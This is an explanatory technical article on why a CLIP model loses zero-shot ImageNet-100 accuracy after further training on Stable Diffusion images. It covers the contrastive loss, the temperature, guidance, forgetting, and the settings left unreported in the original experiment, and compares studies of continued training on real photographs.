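# Loss of zero-shot accuracy in CLIP models trained further on AI-generated images

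## How CLIP classifies images, and how images are generated

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. It could then sort photographs into categories it had not been trained to label, which is called zero-shot classification. Further training can reduce this ability. Balestriero, Van Assel and colleagues (2025), in *stable-pretraining-v1*, measured a loss of 18.7 percentage points in zero-shot accuracy after one pass over images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The proposed explanations depend on how CLIP's training objective works and how Stable Diffusion generates images.

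### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder, which converts a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder, which converts a caption into a vector of the same length. In most of the experiments on CLIP, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches. Names like ViT-B/32 give the size of the network (B for base, L for large) and the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-B/32 cuts each image into 49 patches, and ViT-B/16 cuts it into 196.

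CLIP rescales every vector to length 1, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the similarity of the pair.

Training proceeds in batches of *N* image-caption pairs. Each batch allows *N*² pairings of an image with a caption, of which only *N* are real. The contrastive loss pulls the real pairs together and pushes the others apart. Write *s<sub>ij</sub>* for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, and τ for a positive number called the temperature. The image half of the loss is

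$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The text half, *L*<sub>text</sub>, is the same expression with *s<sub>ji</sub>* in the denominator, so it measures how well the model matches each caption to its image among all the images in the batch. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

A batch of three pairs is enough to see it work. The similarities here are made up:

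| | "a beagle asleep on a sofa" | "a foxhound in a field" | "a red teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle image | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| foxhound image | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| teapot image | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

With τ = 0.07, dividing the beagle image's row by τ gives 4.29, 3.57 and 1.43. Softmax exponentiates these values and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving probabilities of 64.6%, 31.6% and 3.7% for the three captions. The beagle image contributes −ln 0.646, or 0.44, to the loss. The foxhound image contributes 0.35 and the teapot image 0.10, for an average of 0.30. The same calculation down the columns also gives 0.30, so that is the loss for the batch. A model that gave all three captions equal probability would have a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

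Dividing by τ compensates for the narrow range of the cosines. Without it, the correct caption for the beagle image would get a probability of 36%, barely better than a guess, even though the similarities rank the captions correctly. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but not below 0.01.

The temperature also controls where the training effort goes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, work this out from the gradient of the loss, the quantity that determines how far each training step moves the model. For a mismatched pair, the gradient on *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the softmax probability of that pair divided by τ, which can never exceed

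$$\frac{1}{\tau}\exp\left(-\frac{s_{ii}-s_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

In the example at τ = 0.07, the loss pushes the foxhound caption away from the beagle image about 8.5 times as hard as it pushes the teapot caption. At τ = 0.01, the ratio is about three million. A low temperature therefore confines the update to pairs the model nearly confuses, while a higher one moves nearly every pair in the batch, including those already well separated.

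CLIP's training loss compares each image-caption pair only with the other pairs in its batch. Any feature that distinguishes an image from the others in its batch and also appears in the caption will lower the loss, whether or not it is the object in the image.

### Zero-shot classification and top-*k* accuracy

To classify a photograph, CLIP reuses the matching task with class names in place of captions. Suppose the photograph shows a beagle and the candidate classes are "beagle", "foxhound" and "teapot". Each name goes into a template, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder converts the three resulting sentences into vectors. The image encoder does the same for the photograph. If the photograph's similarities to the three sentences are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.12, the softmax with τ = 0.01 gives 88% to beagle, 12% to foxhound and almost nothing to teapot, so CLIP's answer is beagle.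 Changing the temperature τ changes these probabilities but not the ranking of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

Accuracy depends on the template. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name in a sentence instead of using it alone, and another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Two papers can therefore report different accuracies for the same model if they use different templates.

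The margin in the example is 0.02. If further training nudged the similarities to 0.24 for beagle and 0.26 for foxhound, the answer would be wrong, though beagle would still be in second place. Researchers therefore report accuracy at several depths:

- Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class scores highest. Zero-shot accuracy with no further qualification means this.
- Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest scores.
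- Top-10 accuracy is the share for which it is among the ten highest.

The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, random guessing would give 1% top-1, 5% top-5 and 10% top-10 accuracy. If a model's top-1 accuracy drops a lot and its top-10 accuracy only a little, the correct class has mostly moved a few places down the ranking, and the model is still much more accurate than random guessing.

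### Why a linear probe can give a different answer

A linear probe is a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, that researchers train on labelled examples using the image vectors from a frozen encoder. It does not use the text encoder. A probe works only for the classes in its training labels, as *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) points out, whereas zero-shot classification accepts any list of class names.

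Zero-shot classification, like a linear probe, applies a linear classifier to the image vectors. The zero-shot weights are the text vectors of the class names, while a probe learns its weights from labelled images. With enough labels, the probe's accuracy is therefore roughly an upper limit on zero-shot accuracy with the same image vectors. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot accuracy 10 to 25 points below the probe's on most datasets, and within 3 points of it on only five.

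Suppose further training rotated all the image vectors by the same large angle and left the text vectors unchanged. The distances between images would stay the same and the image vectors would keep all their information about the pictures, so a newly trained probe would do as well as before. But the image vectors would no longer line up with the matching text vectors, and zero-shot accuracy could fall to chance.

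A milder version of this happens in real training. In one run, Wang and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder for one pass over about three million web images to copy the pattern of image-to-image similarities in DINOv2, a vision model that learned without text. The loss did not use captions. Average zero-shot accuracy over 12 datasets fell from 61.8% to 56.6%, while average probe accuracy over 5 datasets went from 44.7% to 44.4%, a change about as large as the variation between repeated runs of their main method. The probe figures are lower because they cover different datasets, so only the changes are comparable. CLIP-Refine, a competing method that the same researchers trained on captioned photographs, instead raised zero-shot accuracy to 62.9% and lowered probe accuracy to 42.3%.

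CLIP-style models trained from scratch show the gap too. In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), models trained on about 2.8 million web pairs scored close to random guessing on Flowers102, a test of 102 flower species, which the paper attributes to the limits of the training data. In *CyCLIP* (2022), a linear probe on a CLIP model's image vectors got 83.5% on the same test. These are separate models, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the image vectors separating the species well enough while the text vectors for the species names don't match them well.

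*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines CLIP's known trouble matching text and images on which attribute belongs to which object. Both the image vectors and the text vectors were found to contain this information. A single linear transformation of the text vectors brought them into much closer agreement with the image vectors, with no change to either encoder, which suggests that a mismatch between image and text vectors can be quite superficial.

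A fall in zero-shot accuracy does not by itself show whether the image encoder no longer captures what distinguishes a beagle from a foxhound, or whether it still does but the text vectors no longer line up with the image vectors. The second kind of damage should be much easier to repair.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion builds on the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder first learns to compress images into a much smaller array of numbers and to expand that array back into pixels. A second network, the denoiser, then learns to estimate the random noise mixed into compressed images. Generation starts from an array of pure noise. At each step, often for 50 or 100 steps, the denoiser estimates the noise and the sampling procedure removes part of it. The autoencoder then expands the result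 into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the denoiser mix those vectors into the compressed image at every step. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, with its weights frozen.

Left at that, the pictures tend to follow the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. The denoiser makes two noise estimates at each step, ε<sub>prompt</sub> with the prompt and ε<sub>none</sub> without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

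$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(\varepsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \varepsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The factor γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Larger values push the image toward whatever sets this prompt apart from images in general. (Ho and Salimans use *w* = γ − 1, so the numbers in their paper are lower by one.)

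Raising the guidance scale γ makes the generated pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans generated small ImageNet-style pictures at a range of scales and scored them in two ways. The Inception score is high when a classifier recognises each picture confidently, and FID measures the distance between the generated pictures as a population and the real ones, so lower is better. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 5 raised the Inception score from 54 to 260. FID was best at γ = 1.1, at 1.55, and had risen to 26 by γ = 5. Each picture had become a clearer example of its class, but the collection looked less like the real photographs. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) reports the same effect with text prompts. As the guidance scale rose, pictures that the text-to-image model GLIDE made from one prompt converged on the same camera angle, colours and object size.

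Guidance scales in everyday use are high by this standard. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) collects millions of Stable Diffusion images with the settings used to generate each one, and the two sample records in the paper have guidance scales of 7 and 11. The ImageNet figures come from a different model and task, so they don't show how much variety Stable Diffusion loses at a scale of 7, though higher guidance presumably reduces variety there too.

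Papers often use the word "synthetic" for both 3D renderings and generated images, meaning the output of text-to-image models. To make a rendering, someone builds a scene out of shapes, materials and lights, and a program computes how it looks from a camera at a known position. The labels that the scene's maker gives to objects are correct by construction. A generated image is a sample from a distribution that the model learned from captioned pictures, with no explicit scene behind it. Its only label is the prompt, which the image may not match. Results about renderings therefore can't be assumed to hold for generated images.

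### Pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the training run that starts from random weights. For CLIP this meant 32 epochs (passes over the data) on the 400 million image-caption pairs, in batches of 32,768. Continued pretraining starts from the released weights and uses the same kind of objective on new pairs, nearly always with far less data and smaller batches. Wang, Li and colleagues, for instance, run one epoch over three million pairs in batches of 1,024. Terms for this vary, with Wang, Li and colleagues calling it post-training and Balestriero and colleagues using both "continue pretraining" and "fine-tuning" for a single run.

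Fine-tuning on labelled classes instead attaches a new classifier to the image encoder and trains both to predict a fixed set of labels, without captions. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) did this to a ViT-B/32 model with 1,600 satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, keeping the text encoder frozen. The model reached 97.2% accuracy on held-out satellite images. On CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of small photographs in 100 classes, it kept 41.2% of its original zero-shot accuracy, falling from about 61% to about 25%. A linear probe, which trains only a classifier on top of the unchanged encoder, reached 85.1% on the satellite images with no loss of zero-shot accuracy.

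Drops in zero-shot accuracy like Xia's are fairly easy to explain, because a loss function built on class labels has no term that keeps image vectors and text vectors aligned. Continued pretraining directly trains the match between images and captions, so a large drop there needs another cause, whether in the new images, their captions or the training settings.

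## The experiment: CLIP trained further on Stable Diffusion images

Balestriero and colleagues ran the experiment to demonstrate stable-pretraining, an open-source library that automates the repetitive parts of training vision models, such as measuring accuracy during training. Their November 2025 paper introduces the library and includes two short case studies. In one, they measured how well a linear probe can classify images using features from different layers of several vision models. In the other, they further trained OpenAI's released CLIP ViT-B/32 for eight epochs on DiffusionDB-2M, a set of two million Stable Diffusion images. After each epoch, they measured the model's zero-shot accuracy on the validation photographs of ImageNet-100. They describe this run in one paragraph and one table.

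### Accuracy over eight epochs

| Epochs completed | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Top-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (released model) | 77.7 | 94.6 | 97.3 |
| 1 | 59.0 | 87.4 | 93.7 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 79.8 | 88.8 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 49.7 | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| 7 | 50.2 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 50.4 | 81.3 | 89.3 |

Top-1 accuracy fell by 18.7 percentage points in the first epoch, 8.7 in the second and 2.1 in the third, then settled at about 50%. After eight epochs the model had lost 27.3 points. Balestriero and colleagues give the first drop as 19%, which is the percentage-point difference, rounded. Relative to its starting accuracy, the model lost 24% in the first epoch and 35% over all eight.

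ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so a subset of 100 classes has 5,000. With that many, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The drop in accuracy is far too large to come from the choice of test photographs, but chance could explain the small changes after epoch 4.

Accuracy fell remarkably fast given how little data caused the drop. One epoch on DiffusionDB-2M covers two million pairs, about 1/6,400 of the 12.8 billion processed in CLIP's original 32 epochs of training.

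The lack of recovery is less surprising. Training on DiffusionDB doesn't optimize the model for classifying ImageNet photographs, so there is no particular reason for more passes over the same images to restore the ability. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, may also have contributed to the plateau. Many training schedules, including the one in the library's own example, lower it towards zero over the run, and accuracy stays roughly the same when the weights barely move. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy had already stopped falling by the middle of the run, when such a schedule is typically still at about half its peak rate.

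### Where the correct class went

Subtracting neighbouring columns of the accuracy figures gives the share of photographs for which the correct class landed in each part of the ranking:

| Rank of the correct class | Before training (%) | After epoch 1 (%) | After epoch 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 77.7 | 59.0 | 50.4 |
| 2nd to 5th | 16.9 | 28.4 | 30.9 |
| 6th to 10th | 2.7 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 11th to 100th | 2.7 | 6.3 | 10.7 |

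Over eight epochs, the share of photographs for which the model ranked the correct class first fell by 27.3 percentage points. The share with the correct class in ranks two to five rose by 14.0 points, the share in ranks six to ten by 5.3, and the share below rank ten by 8.0. So for about half of the net loss, the model still placed the correct class among its top five guesses out of 100. After the eight epochs, the correct class was outside the top ten for 10.7% of photographs, compared with 90% for random guessing.

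But the share of photographs with the correct class ranked outside the top ten quadrupled, and the errors got worse as training went on. After one epoch, the increase in this share equaled 19% of the drop in the share with the correct class ranked first. After eight epochs, it equaled 29%.

The rankings also don't show which classes overtook the correct one. If the model now labels photographs of beagles "foxhound", it has become worse at fine distinctions. If it labels them "teapot", something else has gone wrong, perhaps a shift in the text vectors that makes a few class names score highly for many kinds of pictures. A confusion matrix would separate these cases, but Balestriero and colleagues published only the three accuracy figures per epoch.

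### The images and their prompts

Wang and colleagues built DiffusionDB from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat service. Users typed a prompt and settings into a channel, and a bot ran version 1 of Stable Diffusion and posted the images. All the images date from August 2022. The users had access to the model before its public release, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they were AI art enthusiasts who already knew other image generators.

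The full dataset has 14 million images from 1.8 million different prompts, or nearly eight images per prompt. DiffusionDB-2M repeats prompts less often because, when the bot returned a grid of several images for one request, Wang and colleagues kept one at random. According to *PromptMagician* (2023), it has 1.5 million different prompts for its 2 million images, or about 1.3 images per prompt. Some prompts still repeat because users tried the same words several times.

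If two images with the same prompt land in one batch, the contrastive loss pushes each image away from a caption identical to its own. If no prompt has more than two images, about one in eight random batches of 1,024 would contain such a pair, which is too few to matter much. The rate would be higher if a few prompts account for most of the repeats. Prompts that differ by a word or two, like "a happy dog" and "a sad dog", are probably a more common source of confusion.

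Wang and colleagues converted the prompts to vectors with a CLIP text encoder and plotted them on a two-dimensional map to see what people asked for. The prompts formed two large groups, one about art and one about photography. The photography prompts split further into objects and celebrities, and many of the small groups at the edges centre on artists' names. Common phrases include "highly detailed", "intricate" and "greg rutkowski", the name of a fantasy painter. Users often named a medium, such as digital painting or oil painting, or a kind of lighting. Politicians are also popular, and more than 65,000 of the 14 million images come from prompts that mention Donald Trump.

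The images don't fall into quite the same groups as the prompts. The map of images has a cluster of portraits in place of the prompts' cluster about movies. Wang and colleagues suggest that some pictures meant to look like film stills came out closer to paintings because Stable Diffusion had trouble with photorealistic faces.

The web captions CLIP originally learned from usually accompany existing pictures, while DiffusionDB prompts are instructions for generating new ones. One prompt reads "a keeshond puppy, watercolor painting by jean-baptiste monge, muted colors". The keeshond, a breed of dog, is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but ImageNet's keeshonds are mostly photographs, and only three of the prompt's eleven words concern the dog. Other phrases, such as "trending on artstation" (a website where artists show their work), are meant to make the picture look polished and don't describe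 anything specific in it. Prompts are most often 6 to 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, with a second peak at 75 tokens, where Stable Diffusion cuts them off.

Some images had nothing to do with their prompts. One user asked for Superman with a guidance scale of −1 and got a bowl of soup. To find such mismatches, Wang and colleagues computed the CLIP similarity of each image and its prompt. The average was 0.29, and 13,411 pairs, about one in a thousand, scored more than four standard deviations below it. Very short prompts, non-English prompts and too few generation steps also produced mismatches.

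At that rate, gross mismatches can't explain a loss of 18.7 points. The count is probably too low, since it relies on CLIP to detect mismatches and Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder. An error that CLIP doesn't detect, such as the wrong number of objects, would not be counted. The count also excludes images that Stable Diffusion's filter blurred because it classified them as sexual. DiffusionDB keeps those images with their prompts and marks them so that users can remove them. Balestriero and colleagues do not mention removing any.

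DiffusionDB covers one version of one generator, used by one online community in one month. Wang and colleagues did not test how representative it is even of that community. Photorealistic images from a newer model, with captions written to describe them, could affect CLIP quite differently.

### Unreported settings

Balestriero and colleagues leave out most of what another group would need to repeat the run:

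- **Learning rate.** A rate suited to training from random weights can quickly overwrite what a trained model has learned, on any data. Neither the rate nor its schedule appears in the paper.
- **Batch size.** Batches of 256, the size in the library's example, would give the loss 255 wrong captions to compare with each image, against 32,767 in CLIP's original training. Batch size also changes what "one epoch" means: two million images make about 60 updates at CLIP's original batch size and about 7,800 at 256.
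- **The loss and the captions.** "Continue pretraining" suggests the contrastive loss with the prompts as captions. Balestriero and colleagues never state this, and their library also supports losses that use images alone.
- **Which encoders changed.** They describe the starting point as a "frozen" checkpoint. A model whose weights all stayed frozen would have kept its accuracy, so the word may just mean the weights as OpenAI released them. It could also mean that one of the two encoders stayed fixed.
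- **Repeated runs.** The results appear to come from a single run, with no measure of how much a second one would differ.
- **The test itself.** There is no list of the 100 classes and no text template for the class names. The template probably affects the starting accuracy more than the size of the fall, but a text encoder trained on art prompts might respond to "A photo of a beagle." differently from "beagle".

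The library's public code and documentation fill few of these gaps. The paper prints one program, which trains a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with SimCLR. This method teaches an image encoder to match two altered copies of the same picture and uses no captions. The front page of the documentation, galilai-group's *stable-pretraining*, has the same example as its only complete one, as does the download page for release 0.1.0, *stable-pretraining*. (galilai-group is the account that hosts the code.)

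The library does include components for CLIP, including a zero-shot evaluator. The evaluator's entry in galilai-group's *stable_pretraining.callbacks package* lists the class names and the two encoders among its inputs, but no text template. A user could still write the template into the class names.

The other component is the contrastive loss, whose default temperature could matter a good deal. In rbalestr-lab's *Source code for stable_pretraining.losses.multimodal*, published by Balestriero's group, the temperature τ is 0.07 unless the user passes in the model's own value, which is 0.01 for the released CLIP. In the earlier example with the beagle, the foxhound and the teapot, the model gives the beagle's caption a probability of 99.3% at τ = 0.01, so there is almost nothing left to learn from that image. At 0.07 the probability is 64.6%, and the loss pushes the foxhound caption away about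 seven times as hard. A run that used the default would have started rearranging the vectors of pairs that CLIP already matched correctly, whatever the images looked like. The code doesn't show which value Balestriero and colleagues used.

### From accuracy to "representation quality"

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the run shows "how quickly synthetic data can harm representation quality". They write more cautiously in the table caption that training on generated images "seems to degrade" what the model learned. Both statements concern the image vectors, but the experiment measured zero-shot accuracy, which also depends on how well the text vectors line up with the image vectors.

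A linear probe would have tested the image vectors alone, and would have been easy to add. In the same paper, Balestriero and colleagues report probe accuracies for three other vision models on nine datasets. In their other case study, they train probes on ImageNet-100 itself, and one of the models in that study is MetaCLIP, which is CLIP-style. They also say that attaching a probe takes only a few lines of configuration.

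The zero-shot figures imply that a linear classifier can still get roughly 50% or more of the photographs right using the image vectors after epoch 8. A trained probe might do only slightly better, or it might match a probe on the original model, in which case the image encoder would have lost very little that matters for these classes.

Another simple test would be to swap encoders. Someone with the trained weights could pair the new image encoder with the original text encoder, and the original image encoder with the new text encoder, then measure zero-shot accuracy for both pairs. If only one pair did badly, its new encoder would be the likely source of the damage. If both did, the two encoders may have changed together, or each may have been damaged separately.

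Testing on more datasets would help too. ImageNet-100 consists mostly of photographs, while a large part of DiffusionDB imitates paintings and illustrations. The trained model may have lost less accuracy on drawings, or improved.

The most important omission is a comparison run on real images. The experiment compares CLIP before and after training on DiffusionDB, which shows that this run reduced accuracy but not how much of the loss came from the images being generated. Measuring that would take a second run with the same settings on two million photographs with ordinary captions. If accuracy also fell by 18 points there, the generator would have little to do with the loss. A third run, on the same generated images with captions that describe them, would show how much of the loss came from the prompts.

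Without those runs, at least five explanations remain open, and several could be true at once:

- **Forgetting:** training on new data without the old can erase earlier abilities even when the new data are real photographs.
- **Distribution shift:** the model may have adapted to stylised pictures and prompts full of style words, which differ from ImageNet's photographs and plain class names.
- **Loss of diversity:** generated images may vary less than photographs of the same things, so the model may have stopped using differences that matter in real pictures.
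- **Shortcuts in the loss:** the model may have lowered its loss by matching words like "oil painting" to the look of a picture, while paying less attention to the objects in it.
- **Training settings:** a high learning rate, small batches or the wrong temperature could have damaged CLIP on any dataset.

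## What further training does to CLIP when the images are real

Balestriero and colleagues did not train a second CLIP on photographs, so their run can't show how much of the 18.7-point drop was due to the images being AI-generated. Other groups have trained CLIP further on real images, though mostly with different loss functions and tests. Zero-shot accuracy fell by more than 20 points in some of their models and hardly at all in others.

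### How CLIP forgets

Forgetting happens when a model loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data without the old. In CLIP, it starts because the training loss depends only on the pairs in the current batch. Foxhounds appeared repeatedly during the original training, so whenever the model got worse at recognising them, the loss rose and later updates corrected the error. In a later run on pictures of other things, an update can make the foxhound vectors worse without raising the loss.

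Such updates are common because every image passes through the same weights. An update that improves the match for a painted dragon also shifts the vector of a photographed beagle, at least slightly. Ding, Liu and colleagues point out in *Don't Stop Learning* (2022) that the text encoder also produces the classifier weights for every class name, so adjusting it for some names changes the weights for all the others. They suspect that CLIP's margins are small, as in the earlier beagle example, because its training never dealt with classes as such.

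Small batches make this worse even when the new data include the old subjects. The loss separates beagles from foxhounds only when both appear in the same batch. Suppose one caption in 5,000 mentions a foxhound. At CLIP's original batch size of 32,768, a beagle picture is compared with six or seven foxhound captions per batch on average. At a batch size of 256, about one batch in twenty contains a foxhound caption.

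Training also can't resume exactly where it stopped. AdamW, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to set the size of the next step. According to *DIET-CP* (Rodas, Montesino et al., 2025), developers usually release the weights without these averages. A new run starts the averages from zero, and its first step moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start limits the damage. OpenAI also kept CLIP's training pairs private, so outsiders who want to mix the old data back in have to use substitutes.

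### Fine-tuning on class names

Ding and colleagues started from CLIP ViT-B/32, the same size Balestriero and colleagues used. They cut about 597,000 objects out of MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, and trained the model to choose the right name for each from a list of 80, such as "zebra" or "toaster". Fifteen epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy on those 80 classes from 25.4% to 74.2%, but lowered zero-shot accuracy on 351 ImageNet classes from 62.62% to 44.17%.

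The model also got worse at matching MSCOCO photographs with their captions. After the training, the share of photographs for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 69.3% to 32.5%, although the photographs show the classes it had just been trained on.

Zero-shot accuracy fell to 38.84% when only the image encoder was trained further, and to 56.44% when only the text encoder was.

Ding and colleagues avoided most of the accuracy loss by adding 100 nonsense sentences of ten random words to each batch and penalising the model for matching images to them differently from the original CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 62.03%, and accuracy on the new classes still reached 72.8%. The photographs were the same with and without the penalty, so most of the drop came from a training objective that did nothing to preserve the old abilities.

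In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zheng, Ma and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 CLIP model on eleven labelled datasets in turn, including aircraft, textures, flowers, handwritten digits, cars and scenes. Each dataset got 1,000 updates of 64 images. Their transfer score averages the model's accuracy on datasets it has not reached yet. The original CLIP scores 69.4%, and the model they trained scored 44.6%.

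In the first step of the sequence, Zheng and colleagues trained the model on 3,334 photographs of aircraft for 1,000 updates, or about 19 passes. This training alone lowered its accuracy on Caltech101, a test of 101 kinds of object, from 88.4% to 67.1%.

Their remedy also uses the original CLIP as a reference. At each step, both models process photographs from ImageNet together with unrelated sentences, and the loss penalises any change in how strongly each photograph matches each sentence. The method requires no labels or true captions. It raised the transfer score from 44.6% to 58.9%. Adding weight averaging and a penalty on weight changes raised it to 68.1%. The final model also scored higher on the eleven datasets it had trained on, at 83.6% against 77.3%.

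The variety of the reference photographs mattered more than their number. In one set of comparisons, cutting them from 100,000 to 1,000 lowered the transfer score only from 56.8% to 56.3%, while drawing them all from a single class lowered it to 53.1%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained CLIP on ImageNet-100, ten classes at a time. Plain fine-tuning ended at 70.7%, below the 74.9% that the original CLIP reaches with no further training. Similarly, *CLIP model is an Efficient Continual Learner* (2022) reports that a frozen CLIP beat methods designed for learning new classes in sequence in most settings across five benchmarks, including ImageNet-100.

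### Feature distortion and the learning rate

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that, in a simple network, even a very low learning rate does not prevent the damage.

Their network has a linear feature extractor followed by a linear final layer, called the head. A tiny version illustrates the argument. The inputs have two coordinates, and the right answer is *x*₁ + *x*₂. The model computes *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the features and *v* is the head. Pretraining has found perfect features, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so the head only has to go from *v* = 0 to *v* = 1. Every new training example has *x*₂ = 0.

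A linear probe trains only the head. It reaches *v* = 1, and the model is right on every input. Fine-tuning changes the features too, but *b*₂ gets no gradient because *x*₂ is always 0. The head and *b*₁ grow together and stop once their product is 1. With very small steps, *v*² − *b*₁² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends where

$$v\,b_1 = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad v^2 - b_1^2 = -1, \qquad\text{giving}\quad v \approx 0.79,\; b_1 \approx 1.27$$

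The model now fits the training data perfectly, but on an input with *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. A lower learning rate only slows training. Stopping early doesn't help either, because *v* never exceeds 0.79 during training.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Across ten tests on data unlike the training data, fine-tuned models averaged 59.3% accuracy and linear probes 66.2%. On data like the training data, fine-tuned models averaged 85.1% and linear probes 82.9%. For a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy on drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes was 52.4% after fine-tuning and 70.6% with a linear probe. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the best average on the ten tests, 68.9%, because the features change less when the head starts near its right value.

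Continued pretraining of CLIP has no untrained head, because the text encoder serves as the head and its vectors already line up with the image vectors. If Kumar and colleagues' argument applies here, the distortion should be small when the new captions resemble the old ones, and larger when CLIP's vectors for the new captions match the images poorly, as may happen with prompts made up largely of style words. But nobody has proved this for the contrastive loss.

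The learning rate still matters, because large steps do damage of their own. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining*, started from the 10⁻³ used to pretrain CLIP-style models with batches of 88,064. Scaling that rate in proportion to their own batch size of 512 gives 5.8 × 10⁻⁶, and they settled on 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the pretraining rate. Higher rates caused much more forgetting, especially early on, and lower ones limited what the model learned.

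### Continued pretraining on captioned images

Roth and colleagues' experiment is closer to the DiffusionDB experiment than the fine-tuning studies are, since it kept the contrastive loss and trained on image-caption pairs. They started from a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs from the web. They trained it on 41 datasets over 20 successive updates and tested it on 22 others. New data made up a third of the training mix, data from earlier updates another third, and web pairs the rest.

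Zero-shot accuracy on the 22 held-out datasets fell by about 3.2 percentage points. Models roughly three to nine times as large lost at most 1.5 points. Accuracy also depended on the order of the data, with the ViT-B/16 ending at 64.4% when each update drew on classes from many datasets and at 62.8% when the datasets came one after another.

Replaying data from the earlier updates helped more than replaying web pairs. Dropping the earlier updates from the mix lowered held-out accuracy by a further 2.5 points, while cutting the web pairs from a third of the mix to 5% lowered it by 0.3. Merging the weights after each update with the previous ones reduced forgetting further and raised held-out accuracy during the first few updates. Without merging, the model forgot most in those first updates, and Balestriero and colleagues' model also lost the most at the start.

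The softmax temperature mattered more than any of these choices. Roth and colleagues started it at 0.01, the value CLIP had reached in pretraining. Starting at 0.1 instead cut held-out accuracy by about 20%, and higher values were worse. If the DiffusionDB run used the library's default of 0.07, much of its accuracy loss might have occurred with photographs too.

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, studied the case where the new data resemble the old. They sorted image-text pairs from the web by the year they first appeared online and trained a ViT-B/16 on them in yearly steps from 2016 to 2022. In their largest experiment, a model trained only on each new year's data ended at 66.5% on ImageNet. A model that also replayed all the earlier years reached 71.6% with the same computation. Training from scratch on all the data, with about four times the computation, gave 73.3%.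 The 5.1-point gap between the first two models measures the benefit of replay, not a drop from a starting accuracy.

Garg and colleagues advise against lowering the peak learning rate after the first year of data, as most people do when fine-tuning, because it made their models worse. At a high rate, the loss jumped at the start of each new year's data and then fell faster than in training from scratch. The model probably recovers quickly because one year's web images look much like the last year's, so it can relearn what it lost. A model trained further on DiffusionDB would have little chance to relearn ImageNet's classes this way.

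Further training on captioned photographs doesn't have to lower zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly with CLIP-Refine, a competing method that Wang, Li and colleagues tested alongside their own.

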